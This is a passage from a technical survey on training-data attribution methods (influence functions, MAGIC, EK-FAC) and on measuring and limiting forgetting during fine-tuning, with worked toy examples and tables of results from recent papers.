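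Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, address removal. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel. We now give one example a little extra weight, ε. Its gradient adds a push of ε∇L, and the weights move until the others balance it. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss (its curvature), the balance requires HΔθ + ε∇L = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L. Any quantity f that depends on the weights therefore changes, per unit of extra weight, by

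−∇f · H⁻¹∇L.

Removing one of n examples corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

In a model with two weights, suppose the loss f on a query has gradient (0.6, 0.8), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the query gradient are 0.6 and 0.8, so they seem to matter about equally. But if the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first product by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, giving 0.06 and 0.8. The second example now matters about 13 times as much as the first. With a query gradient of (0.8, 0.6), the same correction would reverse the ranking, changing the products from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.08 and 0.6.

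When the average training loss has high curvature along a weight, it rises quickly as that weight moves, so updates on the other examples push the weight back. Koh and Liang call this "resistance". Suppose one weight has curvature 10 and another has curvature 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each later step undoes 10 percent of a shift in the first weight but only 1 percent of a shift in the second. After 100 steps, about 0.003 percent of the first shift remains, compared with 37 percent of the second. TracIn counts the full original shift for both weights.

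Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best setting of its weights. For each of the 500 digit images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. In the earlier model whose output is a·b, every pair of weights with a product of 2 is a solution. The curvature is zero along these solutions, so H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative in some directions. The standard fix, damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

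Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. It differs from retraining mainly because retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum, damping penalises changes to the weights, and further training changes an unfinished model even if nobody removes anything. The formula comes much closer to the result of starting from the trained model and raising its loss on the chosen example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. Bae and colleagues call this result the *proximal Bregman response function*.

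Researchers deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, from the training data of image classifiers of several designs. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured results.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
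| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is rough because it is based on only 20 deletions, but the first column is near zero for every network. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually want. That may be enough for finding mislabelled data, but not for a developer who plans to delete some data and train again.

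*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation and extended the calculation to language models of up to 52 billion weights. For the largest, the matrix H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the researchers used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature with much smaller matrices. They showed that the calculation was feasible at that size, but checking its predictions would have required retraining such a model many times.

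### Following the training path

Another group of methods tracks how an example's effect on the weights changes over the rest of the run. If the example enters at step s, it shifts the weights by −η∇L, and each later step t multiplies that shift by approximately I − ηHₜ. In the two-weight example, those factors are 0.9 and 0.99. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this calculation accounts for the learning-rate schedule and the example's position in training, and doesn't need a unique minimum. However, it needs information from earlier in training, because the final weights don't determine the earlier curvatures. The paper's method, SOURCE, reduces computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

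*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids that approximation. It works backwards through the whole training run, including Adam's running averages, to find how the query's loss depends on the weight given to each training example. The result is a *metagradient*, a gradient taken through the training procedure. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one metagradient gives a prediction for any set of removed examples, because we can add up the entries for that set.

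The prediction is approximate even though the derivative is exact, because a derivative describes small changes and removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0. MAGIC also requires a *smooth* training procedure, in which slightly different data weights lead to only slightly different derivatives. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the method predicts how one particular run would have changed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead tries to predict how removing data would change the distribution of results over random training runs.

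### How well the estimates predict retraining

In the standard test of an attribution method, researchers retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, and measure the loss on a query. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the losses the method predicts and the actual losses, averaged over queries.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on instruction data and removed random 1 percent subsets of the data. MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, did no better than guessing. Across the three settings they tested, MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 percent.

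Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Bergson*, using their own open-source versions of the methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text, retrained it 400 times and used 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
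| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

If the losses roughly follow a bell curve, a method with a correlation of 0.98 picks the better of two retrained models about 94 percent of the time. A method with a correlation of 0.26 does so about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Other tests of methods that need little compute gave similarly low scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports 0.11 for its method on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million weights, after a wide search for good settings. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), TRAK scored 0.16 on fine-tuned GPT-2. It scored slightly higher with gradients from the model before fine-tuning, which is surprising because the method is meant to trace the effects of fine-tuning.

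In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of error in methods that follow the training path. These methods often assume plain gradient descent even when developers train with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. They left one example out of a single update, continued training as before, and compared the change in loss with two estimates.

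| Learning rate | Correlation, assuming plain gradient descent | Correlation, modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Modelling the right optimiser helped at every learning rate. The remaining error came mostly from the first-order approximation. In smaller networks, Deng and colleagues found that this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the omitted update. Their correlations are not directly comparable with MAGIC's, because leaving one example out of one update has a much smaller effect than removing 1 percent of the data.

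Even MAGIC can fail on a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backwards through the 30,518 steps of one run, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Even at 0.4 percent, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and nearly 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. When they traced only 100 steps of a larger model's run, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the same retrained models, plain gradient dot products at a single checkpoint had a correlation close to zero.

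Lee and colleagues also changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and rescored the same blocks of text. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations of at most 0.09. So a block of text with a high MAGIC score in one run may matter little in another.

Broad categories of data were more stable across runs. Worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so this result doesn't separate learning arithmetic from learning the format.

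### Removing examples to change behaviour

Developers usually want to change a behaviour rather than predict the loss on one passage, and some attempts to do so have worked. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on text related to biosecurity, used MAGIC to score every token, and retrained without the 10 percent of tokens that had helped most. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

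Approximate methods have also had some success with small datasets that make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the data. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranked the examples in four such datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, by influence, then retrained without the most or least influential ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reports that its own method, which uses interpretability tools, gave the best results on all four datasets, though approximations that needed less compute often matched ordinary influence functions.

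*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise found that training on examples with high influence scores produced more misbehaviour than training on those with low scores. The top examples differed between models, and the researchers could not convincingly explain what made them influential. Ratings of how wrong and how assertive the advice was correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting data by those ratings worked less well than selecting it by influence score.

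*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports much worse results, with influence functions performing poorly in most of its settings. It argues that their basic flaw is that they measure changes in weights, which need not change behaviour. This criticism is only partly fair, because the formula does include an output through ∇f. But f is usually the loss on a fixed answer, which can change without affecting what the model writes.

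Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) examines broad habits that OLMo models acquired during supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They tried many standard methods of finding the responsible examples, but removing the examples these methods identified and retraining often had very little effect. One possible reason is that thousands of examples teach the same habit, so those left after filtering are still enough to teach it.

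In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5 percent of the data for four models with one to seven billion parameters, keeping the training order fixed. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight in training had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they kept the prompts but rewrote the answers to either decline or attempt the question, the models' behaviour changed as intended, and by more than when they rewrote random examples.

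They repeated the experiment with refusals of unsafe requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The model from the unmodified training run scored 0.841. The chosen examples are those that EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
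| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the chosen examples should have made the model safer, but its score fell. Deleting them did less harm than deleting random ones, but rewriting them to discourage refusal did far more harm than rewriting random ones. On one other safety test, however, the chosen and random examples gave nearly the same result (0.334 and 0.346). Rewriting the chosen answers to encourage refusal also lowered the score on a test of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, from 0.516 to 0.252.

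Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can be good places to intervene even when reweighting them does little. This doesn't show that influence scores predict what happens when someone deletes the data, which is what the sceptics doubted. In the first experiment, examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, so the scores may mainly identify prompts related to the behaviour. Rewriting the answer to such a prompt then changes what the model learns from it.

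*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked relevance more directly by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of data about grammar and facts. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A simpler search may be enough for a developer who only needs relevant examples. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing, found that no attribution method was best on every task and that simple baselines without attribution were sometimes good enough.

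## Why the size of a weight change does not give the size of a behaviour change

We can measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model by the distance between its old and new weights, or by comparing its old and new answer probabilities on a set of prompts. Weight distance is easier to measure because it needs no prompts, but it predicted relearning poorly in the unlearning experiments. Comparing probabilities is closer to what users notice, but the result depends on which prompts we choose. For small changes, a simple formula links the two measures. Research on forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, lets us test how useful each measure is.

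### The link for small changes

Suppose training changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. The KL divergence between the old and new output distributions has its minimum at Δθ = 0. Its slope there is zero, so the leading term is quadratic:

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, with one row and one column for each weight. To compute it, we sample an answer from the model, take the gradient of that answer's log-probability, multiply every pair of entries in the gradient, and average over many answers and prompts. For one-token answers, F is the average over prompts of Jᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian. F therefore contains the same sensitivities as the kernel, arranged by weight instead of by output. Swapping the two distributions does not change the quadratic term, so their order matters only for larger changes.

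Consider a model that answers "yes" or "no". The logit of "no" is always 0, and the logit of "yes" is θ₁ + 0.01θ₂. Both weights start at zero, so the probability of "yes" is 0.5.

| Change in the weights | Distance moved | Probability of "yes" afterwards | KL by the formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₂ rises by 10 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| θ₁ rises by 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
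| θ₁ rises by 1 and θ₂ falls by 100 | about 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₁ rises by 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 3.13 | 1.81 |

The first change is ten times as long as the second but has about a hundredth of the effect. The third is the longest and has no effect. In the last row, the change is too large for the formula to be accurate. The order of the distributions also matters there, and the exact KL is 0.65 with the new distribution first.

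F also depends on the model's current probabilities. If the logit of "yes" started at 5 instead of 0, raising θ₁ by 1 would give a KL of only about 0.0025, because the probability of "yes" would already be close to 1. F depends on the prompts too. In the earlier toy model of joy and sand, the weight *b* affects only the joy prompt, so its entries in F are zero if we average over prompts about sand.

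### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a training method on this link in 2017. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) protects an old task while a model learns a new one, by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ F_kk (θ_k − θ*_k)².

Here θ* is the vector of weights after the old task, F_kk is the diagonal entry of F for weight k, measured on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that affect the old task's outputs more. In the yes/no model, the spring on θ₁ is 10,000 times as stiff as the one on θ₂.

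EWC uses only the diagonal of F because the full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. The diagonal ignores how weights act together. In the yes/no model, raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 100 leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.5, while raising θ₁ by 1 and θ₂ by 100 increases it to 0.88. The diagonal penalty is the same for both changes, 0.25 when λ is 1.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Luo and colleagues of the previous section) derives a version of this penalty for reinforcement learning. It computes F from answers that the old model writes, whereas EWC uses fixed prompts and labels. Both methods need data from the old task to compute F, and both penalties are only as good as the quadratic approximation.

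### Testing both distances on forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. They first compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts for both. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a seven-billion-weight robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, the example answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

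A training method can seem to cause less forgetting simply because the model has learned less. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the methods' best old-task scores at the same new-task score. For the language models, the old tasks included general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and writing code. As the new-task score rose, the old-task scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. The SFT runs on chemistry showed the same tradeoff when repeated with models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

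To compare many possible predictors, the researchers used a three-layer network, small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. They first taught it to name items of clothing in pictures and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, training it on both tasks together. For the second task, the network answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Including checkpoints from the middle of training, this gave about 500 results for each training method.

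The table gives the R² for a quadratic curve fitted to predict forgetting from each measurement. The output measurements all use pictures of digits from the new task.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, original model first ("forward") | 0.96 |
| KL, fine-tuned model first ("reverse") | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
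| Weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forward KL grows most when training makes answers that the model used to give rare. Its lead over reverse KL is small, but both did far better than any measure of the weights. (The researchers also considered how many weights changed, but the apparent sparsity came from low-precision arithmetic.)

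One measure of weight change scaled each parameter's change by F, calculated on the old task. This is close to what EWC penalises, and for small changes it should track the old task's KL, but its R² was only 0.58. The most likely reason is that the weights changed too much for the quadratic approximation to hold, although the paper does not test this.

Forward KL fit forgetting less closely in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They report that no weight measure tracked forgetting consistently in any of their experiments, but the detailed comparison in the table comes only from the small network.

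### Choosing labels that keep the model close

A correlation across training runs could arise because a third factor, such as the learning rate, affects both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the KL directly by choosing different labels for SFT.

Suppose the original network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. Always labelling such pictures "0" would teach the network to be perfectly accurate, and so would labelling them with each even digit a fifth of the time. The second option only rescales the probabilities of answers that were already correct. Its reverse KL from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, compared with −ln 0.16, or 1.83, for the first. The researchers call the closest accurate distribution the *oracle*. (The formula in their appendix uses forward KL, which is infinite for every perfectly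 accurate distribution if the original network ever gives a wrong answer any probability, but rescaling the correct answers is still the natural solution.)

SFT on labels drawn from the oracle forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's tradeoff between accuracy and forgetting. Of two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits, one caused more forgetting than the other at the same accuracy, but the relation between KL and forgetting was the same for both. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the answers it trained on, and SFT could gain the same advantage. In a further comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions, forgetting again depended on whether the model wrote its own training answers, not on whether the method penalised wrong ones.

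Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger KL on the new task should damage old abilities. The one-step formula may explain part of this. If the labels are on average close to the network's own predictions, the average error G is small, so the push on the outputs is small for every prompt, old or new. KL on the new task would then predict forgetting because both depend on the size of that push.

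### Why reinforcement learning might stay close

The paper also has a theorem about why reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a low KL. Suppose a model writes many answers to a prompt and we throw away the wrong ones. The remaining answers follow the model's own distribution, rescaled over the correct answers. Of all perfectly accurate distributions, this is the closest to the model's own in reverse KL. We fit the model to those answers, sample again and repeat. According to the theorem, this process converges to the perfectly accurate model in the chosen family that is closest to the starting point.

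The theorem assumes a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a family of distributions with a particular geometry, called an exponential family. It also assumes that every distribution in the family gives every answer some probability, and that at least one of these distributions is perfectly accurate. These last two assumptions contradict each other if any answer is wrong, so we have to read the theorem as describing a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have the required geometry.

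The theorem also applies only if the model fits the remaining answers exactly at each round, or with errors that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. An ordinary gradient step fits them much less closely. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, a wrong one has 0.5, and we update the logits directly. The closest accurate distribution keeps the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities at 4. A policy-gradient step of size 1 raises their logits by 0.20 and 0.05, which increases the ratio to about 4.6, and later steps increase it further. So the theorem supports the idea that training tends to stay close to the original model, which the experiments also found, but it does not guarantee that a real run ends at the closest solution. It is also a result about reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL.

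*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a simpler model that mixes an old behaviour, with share β, and a new one. If the two never produce the same outputs, the old behaviour's share adds ln[1/(1 − β)] to the loss on new data. This term is smallest when β is zero, so SFT on new data alone removes the old behaviour even if the model already represents both perfectly. The paper's version of reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but its training target explicitly includes that behaviour, which a reward that only checks new answers does not.

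On-policy training can also move a model a long way. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a solution, and the model learns to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing that information. The model writes the training answers itself, but the copy may prefer one style of reasoning among many that work. After training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, one version's score on tool use had fallen from 48.9 percent before the sequence to 9.9 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning through the same sequence left scores on every group of tasks higher than at the start. Wang and colleagues prove that self-distillation generally moves the model further in KL than its success rate requires. They use the relation between KL and forgetting to explain the damage, so their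 results don't test that relation independently.

### Where KL predicts forgetting poorly

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, and then measured KL for two small models on three new tasks. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. Reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case, but the pattern among the other runs was less regular. These are some of the results:

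| Model and new task | Training | KL | Average drop on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | SFT on its own correct answers | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | SFT on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
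| Llama-3.2-1B, number puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

A KL of 3 went with a substantial loss in one case, and a KL of about 71 with a slight gain in another. Some of this may be due to answer length, since longer answers have more tokens over which differences can add up. But that would not explain the first two rows, where the model and the task are the same and the run with the smaller KL forgot more. (The answers that the model wrote itself came from its starting weights, so they became less on-policy as training continued.)

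In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied models learning new facts from two collections of documents, one of invented news reports and one of biomedical texts. They measured KL per token on the training documents and compared it with how much worse the models became at following instructions and at mathematics.

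| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting, instructions | Correlation with forgetting, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations for the biomedical texts are negative, so runs with a larger KL tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of these is. The study therefore doesn't confirm the relation in a new setting, but it is too small to refute it.

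Its other results are harder to attribute to chance. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the news reports lowered its mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5, while its score on a broad set of reasoning problems fell only from 53.7 to 52.3. A penalty on KL during training raised the final mathematics score only to 27.6, though the same penalty almost fully protected mathematics in a smaller Qwen model. The skills that had improved most during the developers' original post-training also tended to fall most, with correlations across seven tasks of 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. We can't tell from one KL figure for a run which of these skills the run has damaged.

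### A stable average with a large loss inside it

Average scores can hide the same problem. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text, on one subject at a time (navigation, medical questions or visual puzzles). When they tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks, the average stayed roughly flat, but some individual scores fell sharply. In the worst case for plain reinforcement learning, a model that had reached 99.8 percent accuracy on the medical questions lost 67 percent of its original score on one benchmark. Counting objects in pictures was among the abilities that declined most.

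If one score falls by 67 percent and the other nine each rise by about 7.4 percent, the average change is zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose reporting a *worst-k curve*, which shows the change on the worst benchmark, then the average change over the worst two, the worst three and so on, up to all ten. They found much less forgetting in four text-only models, so ordinary language models may not show losses this large.

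To check how long EWC's quadratic approximation can be trusted, they also calculated a distance within which they could bound its relative error, then tracked the weights during real training. The weights passed that distance within about 120 steps of 600-step runs. The approximation could still be accurate beyond that point, but nothing guarantees it. In practice, EWC was unreliable. With EWC, forgetting on the medical questions stayed low in the two-billion-weight model, but the four-billion-weight model lost 94 percent of its score on one benchmark.

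Kumar and colleagues compared restricting weights with restricting outputs more directly in experiments on a small network. The network learned to recognise clothing and then trained on even and odd digits, much as in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Without protection against forgetting, its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 percent. The researchers tried twelve methods that changed the optimiser or limited how the weights moved, and the best of these kept clothing accuracy at only around 50 percent. Penalising changes in the network's outputs kept it at 86.6 percent when the inputs were real clothing pictures and 86.4 percent when they were random.

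The success of random inputs is surprising, because earlier methods of this kind assumed that the inputs should resemble the abilities we want to protect.

### Protecting abilities with random text

Kumar and colleagues call the method *content-free anchoring*. For the large models, they generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Before training, they run the original model once over these sequences and record its next-token predictions at each position. During training, they add a penalty when the model's predictions on these sequences change.

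The penalty compares the model's predictions using token *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent tokens. The method averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and penalises the squared distance between the old average and the new one. Moving probability between two tokens with similar embeddings therefore adds little to the penalty, whereas KL, which this penalty doesn't use, treats all tokens as equally different. The penalty gives more weight to positions where the original model had a few plausible next tokens.

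The experiments covered three model sizes on each of the three subjects. With random anchors, the largest loss on any benchmark was between 0.1 and 9.1 percent in all nine combinations. Every existing method tested across the full set lost at least 36 percent on some benchmark. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the new task's prompts had the smallest worst loss of these methods, at 36 percent. Keeping KL low on those prompts therefore did not reliably protect the other abilities, at least with the penalty strengths tested.

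Random text can protect an ability because both use many of the same weights. If an update damages object counting by changing a shared weight, the model's predictions on random text will probably change too, and the penalty will limit the update. Kumar and colleagues express this with a *transfer coefficient*, which is the largest ratio of the effect on the ability to the effect on the anchors among all the directions in which training moves the weights. If the coefficient is 5 and the anchor outputs have changed by 0.001, the ability's outputs have changed by at most 0.005, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

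In the toy model of joy and sand, suppose the sand prompt is an anchor for the joy prompt, and both start with the same probabilities. If training moves only the shared weight *a*, the probabilities for both prompts change equally and the coefficient is 1. If training moves only *b*, the probabilities change for the joy prompt but not for the sand prompt, so the coefficient is infinite and no number of sand prompts would help.

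Real examples have this problem when they cover too few abilities. Kumar and colleagues compared random anchors with real ones, a selection of images and questions covering five kinds of ability. The real anchors worked better when there were 320, but the random ones matched or beat them with 640 or more. On six further benchmarks, the largest loss was 29.9 percent with real anchors and 7.4 percent with random ones. The real anchors preserved the model's ability to read text in images, which they covered, but not its ability to understand diagrams, which they did not cover.

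Random anchors can't detect a change that affects one of the model's abilities but leaves its predictions on random text the same. The anchors here contain no images, for example, so a change confined to the part of the model that processes images would not alter the predictions on them. Random anchors also can't selectively protect an ability close to the new task. Learning the task may require the same weight changes that damage this ability, and a penalty strong enough to prevent those changes would also prevent the learning. We therefore need examples of the old ability to specify what the model should still do.

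Results from Wang and colleagues fit this second limit. After self-distillation on a single subject, scores mostly improved on tasks very similar to the training data or very different from it, and fell most on tasks in between. For example, training on mathematics raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7 to 56.4 percent but lowered the score on difficult science questions from 62.9 to 58.7 percent.

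And because the penalty preserves what the original model did, it preserves bad behaviour along with good.

### From one set of prompts to another

For small changes, KL on the new task is about ½ ΔθᵀF_newΔθ, and KL on an old task is about ½ ΔθᵀF_oldΔθ. The weight change Δθ is the same in both, but the Fisher matrices differ because they average over different prompts. The first KL is a good guide to the second only if the ratio between them is similar across the runs we compare. This is plausible for hundreds of runs that start from the same small network and learn the same task, but much less so when we pool runs on general knowledge, instructions and number puzzles, which may be why the correlation was lower for the pooled runs.

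Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses the old task's prompts instead. The change in a model's average score on that task is at most

B √(H·D/2),

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token, measured on answers that the old model writes. If scores run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 1,000 tokens and D is 0.0001, the score can change by at most 0.22. Once D reaches 0.002, the limit is 1 and the guarantee is empty. A large KL doesn't imply forgetting either, because a model can reword its answers completely and still get them right.

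The KL penalty in common reinforcement-learning methods uses the new task's prompts, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence and found that such a penalty consistently reduced learning but didn't consistently reduce forgetting. Their own method penalises changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. It raised the four-billion-weight Qwen3-VL model's average final accuracy from 55.9 to 67.3 percent, compared with 56.2 percent when they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights. A weight penalty can therefore work well if it is applied to the right weights. But when Kumar and colleagues adapted this method to training on a single subject, the eight-billion-weight model lost 65 percent of its score on one benchmark.

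Even a KL measured on old tasks is an average over prompts, so a value of 0.001 could mean a change of 0.001 on every prompt, or 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. If those few prompts are harmful requests, a developer has to test them separately to find out whether the model still refuses them.

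## Where different fine-tuning methods change the weights

The size of a weight change poorly predicts how a model's answers will change, but its location might be more informative. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix, not confined to a few layers.

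They then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME, and updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the earlier ones on every test, and each weight was within 0.0001 of the same weight in the earlier model.

These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value stayed exactly the same. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent.

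The choice of measure can greatly change the result for a single model. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, Zhu and colleagues found 53.8 percent of the weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the older tolerance and found 77.4 percent unchanged. The gap between reinforcement learning and SFT remains under either measure, but it is smaller than the first study suggested.

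### How rounding hides small updates

Developers usually run language models with weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and a weight has to change by about half that amount to round to a different value.

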